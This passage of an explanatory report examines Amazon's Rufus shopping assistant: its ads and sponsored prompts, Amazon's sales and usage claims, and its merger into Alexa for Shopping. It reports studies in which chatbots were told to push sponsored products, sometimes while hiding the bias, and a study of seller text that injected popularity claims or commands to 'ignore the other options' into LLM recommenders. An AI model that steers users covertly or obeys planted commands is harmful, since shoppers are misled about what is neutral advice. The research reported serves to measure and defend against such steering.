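A shopper who asks Rufus which headphones to buy may never look at search results, so Amazon had a strong reason to put ads in the answers too. But sponsored listings are harder to skip in a list of five products from Rufus than among dozens of search results. Shoppers may also take Rufus's answer for neutral advice, without realizing that it includes ads.

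### The first ads in Rufus

Amazon told advertisers in September 2024 that their ads might appear in Rufus. It would choose the ads using the shopper's search terms and the context of the conversation, according to EMARKETER's *Amazon quietly brings ads to its genAI search engine Rufus*, which drew on a report by the trade magazine Adweek. Amazon declined to show Adweek what the ads would look like and left Rufus out of the performance figures it gave advertisers.

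TechRadar's *Amazon's AI personal shopper is sharing ads with its advice* quotes Amazon's notice: "Rufus may generate accompanying text based on the context of the conversation." In ordinary search, Amazon decides where a sponsored listing goes but does not write a new pitch for each shopper. Rufus's LLM could write one. If a shopper had mentioned running in the rain, the LLM could write that a sponsored shoe grips well on wet roads, and the shopper would find it hard to tell whether this was advice or advertising.

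It is less clear when many shoppers began to see these ads. EMARKETER's *A leaked Amazon pitch deck makes the case for Rufus ads* dates the first tests to 2025, perhaps because few ads appeared in the months after the notice. Intentwise, which sells software to Amazon advertisers, reported that shoppers were increasingly seeing ads during their conversations. Most were Sponsored Products ads, Amazon's format for promoting a single item, and a few were videos. Brands could not choose to advertise specifically in Rufus.

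### A sponsored question

On 11 November 2025, Amazon introduced sponsored prompts, suggested questions that promote a brand or product. Waters (2025), in *Explained*, describes how they looked to shoppers at launch.

A television's product page might list questions for Rufus under the heading "Customers ask," such as "Which TV features are essential for gaming?" Another question, "Which Samsung TVs are good for gaming?", might have a small gray "sponsored" notice. If a shopper taps the sponsored question, Rufus writes an answer, followed by an ad with a button that adds the product to the cart.

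That answer could be entirely true, but the sponsored question limits it to Samsung. A shopper who tapped the first question would instead learn what to look for and could then compare brands. The heading adds to the problem, because Amazon's software wrote the sponsored question and customers may never have asked it.

Another of Waters's examples, "Why choose Product Y as my coffee machine?", invites only reasons to buy the machine. A brand is unlikely to pay for a question about whether removing its glued-on toilet paper holder will damage the wall.

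### What advertisers paid for and could see

Prompts were free for advertisers until 25 March 2026, when Amazon began charging for each click. By then, prompts could appear in search results as well as on product pages. Amazon Ads' *Sponsored Products prompts and Sponsored Brands prompts* (2026) explains that Amazon automatically enrolled existing US campaigns of both types, except those of authors and publishers. Amazon generated the prompts from product pages, the brand's section of the store, the brand's advertising campaigns "and more".

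PPC Land (2026) noted that advertisers did not write the prompts and could not bid on them separately. They could pause a prompt, but their accounts listed only prompts that had received a click. A brand might therefore pay for a click on a question Amazon had written about its product before seeing the question.

Amazon gave advertisers much more information about prompts than it had about the first Rufus ads. They could see each prompt's wording, how often it had appeared, and the clicks, cost and orders that followed. They could not read the full conversations, according to EMARKETER's *Rufus ads open a window into Amazon's AI*, so if Rufus misdescribed a coffee machine after a shopper tapped the prompt, the brand might learn of it only from a return or a bad review.

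Few shoppers seem to have tapped the prompts. The Information, as cited by EMARKETER, reported that one midsized seller had received 88 clicks from prompts since the start of the year, compared with 500,000 from all its Amazon ads. At the reported price of about 31 cents a click, the prompt clicks would have cost roughly $27. This is only one seller, but the 40 shoppers in Sun and colleagues' study also hardly ever tapped a suggested question. Sponsored products inside ordinary answers may have reached many more people, since shoppers could see them without tapping a prompt.

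### Experiments on steering shoppers

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether ads in Rufus change what people buy. Researchers have instead built their own shopping chatbots and instructed them to favor certain products.

In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between two novels by Haruki Murakami, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*. They recruited 601 people in the United Kingdom in January 2024 and analyzed the results of 528. Each person had ten minutes to chat with an assistant based on GPT-4, then said which book they would want to buy in a hypothetical purchase.

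The researchers told the assistant to favor *Norwegian Wood* for some participants and *Kafka on the Shore* for the others. They told it to emphasize that book's strengths and downplay its weaknesses, without lying. When one user said they liked thrillers, for example, it replied that *Kafka on the Shore* had suspense and an intricate puzzle but was not a traditional thriller.

Werner and colleagues compared the two groups and estimated that 36% of people would have switched books if the assistant had favored the other one. They did not test a neutral assistant, but the effect of steering compared with impartial advice was probably smaller. For example, if half of the participants would have chosen *Norwegian Wood* after neutral advice, 68% might have chosen it when the assistant promoted it and 32% when it promoted the other book. Each kind of steering would then have changed the choices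 of 18%.

Afterwards, 39% of participants did not think the assistant had tried to influence them, even though the researchers had told everyone that it served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others. Noticing the steering didn't protect people much, since it still had a significant effect on those who noticed.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran a larger and more realistic test. They had 2,012 US e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, using either a search engine or a chatbot based on one of five LLMs, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing by chance would pick one about 20% of the time.

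| How the researchers promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

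The detection score is an average across participants. Each participant's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were in fact sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

Putting sponsored books first in a chat made little difference compared with search, but instructing the LLM to persuade had a large effect. It then wrote on average 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and often added caveats about the unsponsored books. Outright false claims were rare, so a reader who checked every sentence might still miss the bias.

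The labels are the most relevant part for Rufus, and they did not help much. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% could be due to chance, though the data are also compatible with a drop of ten points. This comparison is a little weaker than the others because the researchers tested the labels in February 2026, on different participants from those who had used the unlabeled chatbot in January.

Disclosing the intent to persuade might work better than a gray "sponsored" notice, which identifies an ad but doesn't warn that the text around it may be one-sided. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that chatbots discussing public policy persuaded people less when the researchers disclosed that intent.

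Participants were probably easy to steer when choosing books. When Salvi and colleagues offered participants a dollar instead of the book they had just chosen, more than 60% took the dollar. Someone spending $400 on a monitor is harder to steer because they care more about the choice and can check the resolution.

How far these results apply to Rufus depends on what Amazon told its LLM to do. The 26.8% result is the closest comparison if Amazon's software only placed a sponsored product next to an impartial answer, but the higher figures are relevant if Amazon also told the LLM to argue for that product. Amazon has said that Rufus may write text to go with an ad, but it has not published its instructions to the LLM, and there is no evidence that it told Rufus to criticize unsponsored products.

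### Sellers can sway a recommendation without buying an ad

Sellers write much of the product-page text that Rufus drew on, so they might influence its recommendations for free and without a "sponsored" label.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, tested how easily this could happen, using general LLMs rather than Rufus. They gave each LLM a shopper's request and a small set of products. One product met every requirement, and each of the others missed one. If the request was for a black leather backpack, for example, a weaker option might be black but made of nylon. The researchers then added a phrase to one of the weaker options and checked whether the LLM still chose the best product.

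A claim that the product had sold thousands of units lowered accuracy most consistently, by 18.5 to 24.5 percentage points across all four leading LLMs. GPT-4o, for example, fell from 86% to 66.5%. A backpack's popularity is some evidence of its quality, but not of whether it is made of leather or nylon.

Other tricks worked on only some of the models. Urgent marketing, such as a claim that only one was left, lowered GPT-4o's score by 18 points but barely affected the other three models. A direct command to ignore the other options and buy this one lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 46 points but had little effect on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. However, the popularity claim lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score more than any other model's, so a newer model is not necessarily safer.

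Tang and colleagues deliberately made the options close in quality. In a similar test with job candidates, the added phrases almost never changed GPT-4o's choice once the best candidate led on two criteria instead of one. However, close calls are common in a store with more than 40,000 cycling gloves. Warning GPT-4o about such tricks in its instructions reduced the popularity claim's effect from 19.5 points to 8.5. Amazon could do better by giving Rufus its own sales figures and ignoring sellers' claims.

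Some sellers were already rewriting their pages for Rufus. EMARKETER reported that they studied the sponsored prompts for clues about what shoppers asked and how Rufus ranked products, then added details such as the reasons for a price. This can help shoppers if the details are true, but it also gives sellers practice in writing for the LLM. Sellers could also use the same reports to learn which flattering phrases work.

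### Amazon's case for ads in a conversation

Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told analysts in April 2026 that advertising would do well in AI shopping. He argued that as a chatbot and a customer narrow down what the customer wants, there are several chances to show relevant products, "many of which will be organic and some of which will be sponsored". Organic products are those nobody has paid to promote.

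Jassy's argument has some merit, because a shopper who asks for a lamp for a child's room lets Amazon choose a much more relevant ad than one who just types "lamp". But the conversations may be shorter than he implies, since most shoppers in Sun and colleagues' study sent Rufus only one or two messages per session.

Amazon Ads' *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026) was published after Alexa for Shopping had replaced Rufus and taken over its ads. It also uses the lamp example, describing a customer's need for "the best lamp for their kid's room" as an engaging advertising moment. But the best lamp may come from a company that doesn't advertise.

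Amazon's published results mostly concern the benefits to advertisers. Nearly 20% of shoppers who interacted with a prompt continued the conversation about that brand. Adding prompts to a Sponsored Brands ad raised conversions by 6%, but Amazon did not explain how it measured this.

Amazon Ads also reported that 7 in 10 customers who bought something after clicking a Sponsored Brands prompt were new to the brand. This is a reasonable reply to EMARKETER's criticism that prompts naming a brand would mainly reach people who had already chosen it. The reply would be stronger if Amazon had given the same figure for its ordinary ads.

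None of these figures measures whether shoppers bought better products. Amazon could test this by randomly showing ads in Rufus's answers to some customers and not others, then comparing what they paid, how often they returned items and how they rated their purchases a few months later. It would also need to publish the share of Rufus's recommendations that were sponsored, since "many" organic products could mean half or nine in ten.

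Outside researchers could do some of this work. They could ask the same questions from many accounts, record which products had a label, and compare their prices and ratings with those of the rest. They could also check whether Rufus described the same shoe more favorably when it was an ad. But they would need to see the LLM's instructions to know whether Amazon had told it to favor sponsored products.

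## The claim of nearly $12 billion in extra sales

In February 2026, Amazon announced that Rufus had helped deliver "nearly $12 billion in incremental annualized sales" the year before. Incremental sales are those that would not have happened without Rufus, so the figure depends on what customers would have bought without it, which nobody can observe. Amazon also said that shoppers who used Rufus were 60% more likely to buy something. That is a much weaker claim, because it only compares people who chose to use Rufus with people who didn't.

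### How many people used Rufus

Amazon published its usage figures in its financial results, on calls with analysts and on its website.

| Date | Figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | "Tens of millions" of questions | Since the launch |
| October 2025 | 250 million customers | 2025 so far |
| November 2025 | Monthly users up 140% or 149%, interactions up 210% | Compared with a year earlier |
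| February 2026 | More than 300 million customers | All of 2025 |
| April 2026 | Monthly users up over 115%, engagement up nearly 400% | Compared with a year earlier |

The 300 million includes customers who asked Rufus one question in 2025 and never opened it again. Monthly figures are more informative because they leave out people who tried Rufus once and gave up, but Amazon gave only the growth in monthly users, not their number. Based on the yearly total, the monthly average could have been anywhere from 25 million, if each customer used Rufus in only one month of 2025, to 300 million, if they all used it every month.

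PYMNTS's *Jassy Bets Big on AI Agents as AWS Surges 22%* combined a yearly count with the growth rate for monthly users when it reported 250 million active customers, "up 140% year over year".

Amazon gave two growth rates for November 2025 on different pages of its site: 140% for monthly users, the figure Jassy had given analysts in October, and 149% for "monthly average users". The higher figure may be more recent or an average over several months. The difference hardly matters, because the number of users had more than doubled either way.

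Interactions grew faster than users, so the average monthly user was interacting with Rufus about a quarter more than a year earlier. Figures that Amazon published in April 2026 imply that engagement per monthly user had more than doubled, though Amazon did not explain what it counted as engagement.

### What counted as using it

Amazon didn't define a "user" either. Customers could open Rufus from the homepage, tap a suggested question on a product page, or come across it in Lens Live, which identifies products through a phone's camera. In Lens Live, Rufus's questions and short summaries appeared below the matching products without the customer asking for them, according to PPC Land. Amazon didn't say whether seeing a summary counted as using Rufus. Customers could also ask Rufus to track a parcel or explain a refund, so some users may not have been shopping.

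Over a year, a loose definition of a Rufus user can include many customers who rarely use it. Suppose a single tap on a suggested question counts, and a customer who visits the store once a week does this on about 1 visit in 30, out of curiosity or by accident. That customer has an 83% chance of being counted as a Rufus user within a year.

PPC Land reported that the advertising-software firm Intentwise estimated Rufus's share of all Amazon searches at 13.7% by October 2024. This is hard to reconcile with Amazon's count, which was below 100 million questions since the launch. Even if Rufus had answered 100 million questions that October alone, a 13.7% share would mean only 730 million searches in the whole store that month, or two or three for each of 300 million customers, which seems far too few. Intentwise may have included searches that led Amazon to display something from Rufus.

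Stackline's *Rufus is gone. What it means, and what it doesn’t* (2026) estimated that shoppers were sending Rufus more than 87 million questions a week by the end of March 2026, compared with 92 million shopping questions a week for ChatGPT. Stackline did not explain how it arrived at either number. It sells brands a service that tracks such questions, so it benefits if they believe that Rufus matters. But the estimate is at least compatible with Amazon's figures. Each of the 300 million yearly users would have asked an average of about one question every three and a half weeks, which suggests that most of them used Rufus only occasionally.

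### Why Rufus users might buy more anyway

The 60% figure first appeared in the results that Amazon released on 30 October 2025. Amazon later specified on its website that the figure referred to purchases during the same shopping trip. It is a relative difference, so if 10% of trips without Rufus ended in a purchase, 16% of trips with Rufus would.

This result could have appeared even if Rufus had no effect on purchases. Suppose there are two kinds of shopper. Keen shoppers have already decided they need something and buy on 30% of their trips, while browsers buy on 5%. Using Rufus doesn't change how often either kind buys. But keen shoppers have more reason to ask questions, so they make up 44% of Rufus users and only 20% of everyone else.

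| | Share who are keen | Purchases by keen shoppers | Purchases by browsers | Trips ending in a purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used Rufus | 44% | 44% × 30% = 13.2% | 56% × 5% = 2.8% | 16% |
| Did not use Rufus | 20% | 20% × 30% = 6% | 80% × 5% = 4% | 10% |

Rufus users are 60% more likely to buy because of who chooses to use Rufus, an effect called selection bias. Removing Rufus would not reduce Amazon's sales.

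Some bias of this kind is likely. Many people met Rufus through suggested questions on product pages, and someone reading about a particular tent is probably closer to buying one than someone looking at the homepage. A long visit also gives a shopper more chances both to use Rufus and to buy something. After the November 2025 upgrades, a customer could type "Order my usual coffee", which might count as a Rufus session that ended in a purchase even though the customer would have bought the coffee anyway.

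Selection could also work the other way. The keenest shoppers may know which coffee they want and buy it without asking anything, while undecided shoppers turn to Rufus. In that case the comparison would understate Rufus's effect. It may also well be that selection explains only part of the difference. If 32% of Rufus users were keen, Rufus users as a whole would have bought on 13% of trips without help, and Rufus would have raised that to 16%, an improvement of about 23%.

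The same problem affects other shopping chatbots. Soper and Day cited early signs from Similarweb, which monitors web traffic, that shoppers who reached a website from ChatGPT were more ready to buy than those who came from a Google search. ChatGPT may have helped them decide, or people already serious about buying may have been more willing to discuss the purchase with a chatbot.

In a November 2025 post, AWS nevertheless credited its engineers' work for the 60%. After describing how they had improved the models' responses and reduced delays, it wrote that "these optimizations" meant Rufus users were 60% more likely to complete a purchase. Faster answers may well help sales, but to show this, AWS would have needed to compare shoppers who got the faster version of Rufus with similar shoppers who got the slower one, rather than comparing users with non-users.

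Jassy repeated the claim in February 2026, telling analysts that users were "about 60% more likely" to buy, as quoted in PYMNTS's *Amazon Q4 Results Show Agentic Shopping Push Beyond AI Spending*. Amazon kept making such comparisons after it replaced Rufus. Digital Commerce 360 quotes Jassy as saying that US customers who used Alexa for Shopping spent 50% more per order than those who didn't.

### What "annualized" means

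Jassy first put a dollar figure on Rufus's effect during the October 2025 call, when he said it was "on track to deliver over $10 billion in incremental annualized sales". The written results from that day don't include the figure. In its February 2026 results, Amazon raised the figure to nearly $12 billion but did not explain the calculation.

An annualized figure is the sales from a shorter period scaled up to a year. If Rufus brought in an extra $1 billion in December, Amazon could report that as $12 billion annualized, even if the total for the whole year was only $7 billion. Amazon did not say which period it used. The words "last year" could mean that $12 billion was the total for 2025, but a full-year total would not need to be annualized.

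The choice of period could explain the whole increase from $10 billion to $12 billion, because people buy more during the holidays. Amazon's North American and international segments, which include its stores, took in $147.2 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $177.8 billion in the fourth, a rise of 21%. If Amazon annualized each quarter separately, that rise would turn $10 billion into about $12 billion with no change in Rufus's share of sales. PPC Land instead took the increase as a sign that customers had adopted Rufus faster during the holidays.

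Twelve billion dollars is about 2% of the $588 billion that those two segments took in during 2025. The true share may be smaller, because it is unclear what Amazon meant by "sales". When a customer buys a $100 tent from an outside seller, Amazon's revenue includes only its fees, but the Rufus figure may include the full $100. Amazon also did not say whether it subtracted returns or included Buy for Me purchases from other retailers.

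### How Amazon linked sales to Rufus

Smith's Fortune article, *Amazon says its AI shopping assistant Rufus is so effective* (2025), gives the fullest account of the method. It reported that the $10 billion was based on "downstream impact", Amazon's internal measure of how much customers spend as a result of using a product or feature, and that Amazon tracked purchases for seven days after a customer used Rufus. ChannelX's *Amazon Rufus on track for $10 billion in sales* (2025) described the rule more simply, saying that Amazon credited a sale to Rufus if the shopper had started with Rufus within the previous seven days.

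If a customer asks Rufus on Monday whether a tent is waterproof and buys the tent on Thursday, Rufus gets credit for the sale under this rule. A window of several days is reasonable because people often think about an expensive purchase before making it. But the customer might have bought the tent anyway after reading the reviews, so to count only extra sales, Amazon would have to subtract those that would have happened without Rufus. Neither account explains whether or how Amazon did this, or whether a bag of dog food that the same customer bought on Friday would count.

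Divided among 300 million users, $12 billion comes to about $40 each. Rufus could easily have caused that much extra spending, since one more pair of headphones or a few smaller items per user in a year would be enough. Amazon could also have arrived at a similar figure if Rufus had no effect on sales. A customer who spends $1,000 a year at Amazon spends about $19 in an average week. If that customer used Rufus in two separate weeks and Amazon credited it with everything they bought in the following seven days, the credited sales would total about $38.

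A seven-day window also can't distinguish extra purchases from those that customers just made sooner. If Rufus reminds someone to buy coffee this week instead of next, this week's sales go up and next week's go down, but only the increase falls within the window.

Downstream impact had a mixed reputation inside Amazon. According to Kanebridge News' *Alexa Is in Millions of Households—and Amazon Is Losing Billions*, a reprint of a 2024 Wall Street Journal report, a team of economists developed it in 2011. It made sense for the Kindle, because people who buy an e-reader usually buy e-books for it. It worked much less well for Echo speakers, which Amazon sold at or below cost, hoping owners would shop by voice. Former employees said the devices team used the top of the estimated range when it presented its case to senior managers. Two teams could also claim the same money. If a customer bought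 an Echo and a Fire TV stick and then joined Prime, both teams could take credit for part of the subscription.

Amazon's devices business lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. Jassy, who became chief executive in 2021, often asked managers to show how they would make a profit without relying on downstream impact. If Smith's account is right, Jassy was using downstream impact himself four years later to promote Rufus. The Rufus figure may still be right, but the measure risks double counting. A customer might read a review highlight, tap an ad and ask Rufus a question before buying one tent, and three teams could claim the sale.

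### How well Amazon can estimate extra spending

Amazon has more careful methods than counting every sale within a week. *Double Machine Learning at Scale to Predict Causal Impact of Customer Actions* (More, Kotwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how Amazon estimates the extra spending that follows from hundreds of customer actions, such as joining a program or streaming a first video, when it can't run an experiment. The paper doesn't mention Rufus or downstream impact, so Amazon may have used a different method for the $12 billion. But the paper's results show how hard it is to remove selection bias, even with Amazon's data.

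Their method uses about 2,000 facts about each customer to make two predictions: how much the customer will spend, and how likely they are to take the action. It then compares the errors in the two predictions:

actual spending − predicted spending = β × (action − predicted chance of action) + error

The action is 1 if the customer took it and 0 if not, and β is the extra spending that the action caused. If the action were using Rufus, a customer might have a 40% predicted chance of using it and predicted spending of $1,000. If she then used Rufus and spent $1,060, her spending would be $60 higher than predicted and her use 0.6 higher, so her data alone would give a β of $100 ($60 ÷ 0.6). The method finds the β that best fits the data from millions of customers. Customers who were already likely to use Rufus and to spend a lot no longer distort the result, as long as the 2,000 facts reveal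 those tendencies.

Past orders often don't show how customers differ. A customer who has just moved house may both ask more questions and buy more furniture, but last year's orders wouldn't show the move. To check for this problem, More and colleagues took customers who had performed an action and pretended they had done it a year earlier. An event that never happened can't change anyone's spending, so a perfect method would find an effect of zero.

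For nine such fake events, the method found effects between 22 and 603, presumably in dollars. Eight were larger than the $40 per user that Amazon's claim implies. The newer method reduced these false effects by only about 2% compared with the one it replaced. Using a chatbot may involve less selection than the actions in the paper, which More and colleagues did not name. But if Amazon estimated Rufus's effect this way, a fairly ordinary amount of bias could account for all $12 billion.

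### What a randomized test would compare

Amazon could avoid the problem by choosing at random which customers can use Rufus. Suppose it hides Rufus from one million customers for a year and leaves it available to another million. Because the groups are random, each should have about the same number of keen shoppers and of people who have just moved house. Any sizable difference in their spending must come from Rufus.

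The comparison has to include everyone in both groups, even people who never open Rufus. If Amazon compared only Rufus users with the group without access, the selection bias would return. Suppose customers with access spend an average of $1,010, those without spend $1,000, and a quarter of those with access use Rufus. The effect is $10 per customer with access, or $40 per user. A year-long test would also show whether customers had bought more or only sooner, and Amazon could subtract returns.

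Such a test would be fairly easy because Amazon controls who sees Rufus and records what everyone buys. More and colleagues note that Amazon can't randomize some customer actions for practical or legal reasons, but hiding a chat icon is simple. Stackline observed that Amazon had been testing Rufus-style questions in the search bar since the fall of 2025 by showing them to only some shoppers. Amazon may well have tested Rufus's effect on sales in the same way, and the $12 billion may even come from such a test. If so, it has not published the result.

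Outside researchers could recruit shoppers and hide Rufus from half of them with a browser extension, but they would need a very large number of people. Some customers spend a few dollars a year and others spend thousands, which makes a $10 difference in average spending very hard to detect. If individual spending has a standard deviation of $1,500, a reliable test would need about 360,000 people in each group.

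### Costs and profit

Amazon has to pay for the goods, the delivery and the chips that run Rufus, so the extra sales are not all profit. Smith cites an April 2025 Business Insider report on Amazon's internal planning documents. In them, Amazon projected that Rufus would indirectly contribute more than $700 million to operating profit in 2025 and $1.2 billion by 2027, including income from ads in Rufus's answers.

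The $700 million forecast fits the later sales claim surprisingly well. Amazon's North American and international segments made an operating profit of about 5.8% of sales in 2025, and 5.8% of $12 billion is about $700 million. This may be a coincidence, since the forecast came months before the sales figures and included advertising. Both numbers could also be based on the same estimate of downstream impact, in which case their agreement would not be independent evidence for either.

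Amazon has not published what Rufus cost to run. Stackline's figure of 87 million questions a week works out to about 4.5 billion a year, so answering each one would have to cost more than 15 cents to use up $700 million. This calculation leaves out engineers' salaries and the cost of training Amazon's own model. PPC Land pointed out two less visible costs: the advertising income Amazon loses when shoppers ask Rufus instead of scrolling through sponsored listings, and the prominent space in the app that Amazon could have used for something else. It is unclear whether Amazon had already subtracted any of these costs in its internal forecast.

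## May 2026: Rufus becomes part of Alexa

On 13 May 2026, three months after crediting Rufus with nearly $12 billion in extra sales, Amazon began replacing it in the United States with Alexa for Shopping. It planned to reach every US customer within a week. The new assistant did what Rufus had done and could also use what customers had told Alexa on their speakers and other devices.

### What ended and what carried on

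Amazon dropped the Rufus name and replaced the pair of chat bubbles that opened the assistant with a cursive letter A. The assistant still had each customer's shopping history and could still compare products, set price alerts and place Auto Buy orders. Modern Retail found it very similar to Rufus in practice and noted that Amazon had already been testing or gradually releasing most of the announced features.

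CNBC's *Amazon Ditches Rufus Chatbot, Launches Alexa Shopping Agent in AI Strategy Pivot* nevertheless reported that Amazon was "axing" the chatbot, while Amazon wrote on its site that Rufus "was renamed". By October, Amazon told customers in a guide that Alexa for Shopping had launched in February 2024, more than two years before it had that name. "Renamed" is more accurate for people who only used the shopping app, since they seem to have lost only an icon.

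| | Rufus before the merger | Alexa for Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Where customers typed questions | Chat window, or the search bar in tests | Chat window or the app's main search bar |
| Memory | Shopping activity and chats with Rufus | Also conversations with Alexa on other devices |
| Price history | 30 or 90 days, then a year from May 2026 | Up to a year |
| Scheduled Actions | In tests or partial release | All US customers |
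| AI overviews in search results | Some customers | All US customers, in stages |
| Echo Show, Amazon's speaker with a screen | Only part of the store | The full store, by voice or touch |

The biggest change within the app was to the search bar, because customers no longer had to notice an icon to use the assistant. If they typed "Where is my order?" or "Compare Kindles" into the search bar, the assistant could answer. An ordinary search might also bring up an AI overview above the products, with a summary of the category and what to look for.

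Rufus had sometimes failed to recognize questions. When the Cornell researchers typed "this here jacket machine washable?" into the chat, it searched for other jackets. A customer who opens a chat window has at least shown that they want to ask something, but most of what people type into a search bar is a search. Amazon may have fixed the problem by May 2026, though nobody seems to have published a test.

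Scheduled Actions are tasks that the assistant carries out later or repeatedly, such as adding snacks to the cart every month. They can have several conditions. In one of Amazon's examples, a customer asks for a sunscreen if the price drops to $10 and they haven't bought it in the past two months. Auto Buy would order the sunscreen at $10 even if the customer had bought it the week before. Unlike Auto Buy, a Scheduled Action only notifies the customer or fills the cart, so the customer can check the items before paying.

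Amazon described the result as one assistant, but it still worked differently depending on where customers used it. According to Amazon's help page *About Alexa for Shopping*, customers who asked it to turn on the living room lights while in the store might have to continue in the Alexa app or on Alexa.com.

### What shared memory added

In Amazon's best-known example, a parent talks with Alexa on an Echo about ideas for a daughter's science fair project, and they settle on a homemade volcano. The next day, the parent opens the shopping app and asks for supplies for the science fair project "that we talked about". Alexa for Shopping recommends supplies for the volcano, and they arrive that evening.

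Rufus would have had to ask what the project was, or guess, because the Echo conversation took place outside the store. Amazon's software now has to save something from that conversation, work out the next day that the parent is referring to it, and add the volcano to the LLM's input. Amazon did not say whether it uses the full conversation or a short summary.

The benefit in this case is small, because the parent could have typed "supplies for a homemade volcano", which is shorter than the request in Amazon's example.

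Another of Amazon's examples is more convincing. A customer types that their dishwasher is flashing the code E07 but doesn't mention the brand. They had earlier used an Echo Show to research detergent pods for a Bosch dishwasher, so the assistant explains that the code signals a drying problem and suggests some things to try before calling a technician. Here the assistant's memory supplies the brand, which the customer didn't think to include. But the remembered brand could be wrong if the pods were for the customer's mother or the customer has since replaced the Bosch, and the customer would have trouble noticing the mistake unless the answer named the brand.

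Information also passes from the store to the speaker. A customer can set a price alert for a laptop in the app, hear from an Echo a few days later that the price has dropped, and tell Alexa to buy it. This is convenient, but other people in the room can hear the alert too. In Amazon's example, the laptop is for the customer's college student, so the alert could spoil a surprise.

### What customers could see and delete

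Before the merger, conversations with an Echo and searches in Amazon's store could affect each other much less. Alexa for Shopping remembers conversations in the store, on Echo devices, Fire tablets and Fire TV, in the Alexa app and on Alexa.com, and combines them under the profile the customer is logged into. Families often share an Echo, so a child's conversation about dinosaurs may affect what the store suggests to a parent, unless Alexa recognizes that someone else is speaking.

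People also tell a smart speaker things they might not tell a shop. Someone who asks an Echo about early signs of pregnancy probably isn't thinking about what Amazon's store will recommend the next day. Amazon advises customers who don't want it to use their sensitive personal data not to share that data with Alexa. This advice is hard to follow on a device that also answers general questions, and it doesn't help with anything the customer has already said.

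Customers could review and manage their conversations, including those about shopping, on a page called Review Alexa History. As with Rufus, they could also ask the assistant what it knew about them and correct it. Amazon told Blake that Canadians could remove such details by asking, and CoRRiENTE reported the same for Japan.

A stored detail and the conversation it came from seem to be separate records with separate controls, so a customer who tells Alexa to forget a dietary need may still find the conversation in the history. Neither Amazon's announcement nor its help page mentioned a way to use both the Echo and the store while keeping their memories separate, or whether a conversation on an Echo could affect the ads a customer saw while shopping. The help page referred readers to Amazon's general privacy notice for how the company used personal information.

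Axios pointed out that the new assistant relied heavily on Amazon keeping this history. A parent who deleted the science fair conversation would have to explain the volcano again. Deleting the history would still be worthwhile for many people, because it may include years of conversations at home and repeating a few words takes seconds.

### Why Amazon merged them

Amazon explained the change by saying that customers should not have to start over when they moved from one device to another. This explains why it connected Rufus's memory to Alexa's, but not why it gave up the name, since it could have shared the volcano conversation with an assistant called Rufus.

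E-commerce analyst Juozas Kaziukėnas gave Modern Retail two reasons for using the Alexa name. Amazon had two assistants with increasingly similar abilities, which was hard to justify to customers. Alexa was also the stronger brand, and he expected more people to use the assistant under a name they already knew.

Alexa was well known, but not for shopping. The Information reported in 2018 that only 2% of people with Alexa devices had used them to buy something by voice that year, a figure Amazon disputed. Amazon later told Modern Retail that customers made three times as many purchases with Alexa+ devices as with the original Alexa, but that could still be a small number if voice purchases had been rare. Kaziukėnas saw the merger as a second chance for Alexa to become a real shopping assistant.

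Competition probably mattered too. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity had all released tools for researching or buying products, and some retailers were making deals to sell through them. Modern Retail described some of these efforts as underwhelming, but Amazon had good reason not to wait for them to improve. A general chatbot can look up a dishwasher's error code on the web, but it is less likely to know which dishwasher the customer owns, what they paid for it and where they live. Amazon already had much of this information, and combining it gave customers a reason to begin their shopping on Amazon instead of in ChatGPT.

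A less flattering explanation is that Rufus had failed. Andy Jassy mentioned Alexa six times but never Rufus in his 5,000-word annual letter to shareholders, which was largely about AI. Amazon also never removed Rufus's beta label. But Jassy may have left Rufus out because Amazon had already decided to change the name, and that spring he was still telling analysts that he wanted Rufus to become "the best shopping assistant anywhere".

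The evidence that Rufus failed as a product is weak. Amazon reported in April that monthly users had more than doubled in a year. Usage figures don't measure the quality of the chatbot's advice, but Amazon is unlikely to have moved it into the search bar, beside valuable sponsored listings, if it considered the product a failure. The brand may have been a disappointment. Kaziukėnas thought consumers knew the name far less well than Alexa, even after 300 million people had used Rufus in a year.

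### Counting users after the merger

Amazon's yearly count of users rose from more than 300 million for 2025 to 350 million, then to more than 400 million for the 12 months before its 29 October 2026 results. Constantin (2026), in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*, reported the last figure as the number of customers who had used Alexa for Shopping.

Many of the people counted must have used Rufus, because the US assistant was still called that for more than half of those 12 months. The count is also larger than the US population of about 340 million, so it must include other countries, and Amazon did not replace Rufus in Canada, Germany and Japan until November. Amazon treats the two as one product, so it can reasonably count their users together, but the figure can't show how many people tried the assistant because of the merger.

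The 300 million and 400 million counts also overlap. A customer who used Rufus in November 2025 is in both, even if they never tried Alexa for Shopping.

Amazon also reported that interactions had grown 570% in a year, to nearly seven times the earlier level. The number of yearly users had grown by roughly 60% since October 2025, when Amazon gave it as 250 million, so the average user was interacting with the assistant about four times as much. The search bar may be one cause, because someone who had always typed "AA batteries" there could now type "When did I last order AA batteries?" and add to the total.

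Some of the growth may have had little to do with choosing products. By the end of October, the assistant could carry out more than 100 everyday actions, such as skipping a regular delivery, checking a gift card balance or explaining an unfamiliar charge. It could also follow news outside the store and notify customers when an author released a book or an artist announced a tour. Amazon did not say whether it counted each of these as an interaction, or whether it counted an AI overview when the customer had only run a product search.

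### The replacement abroad

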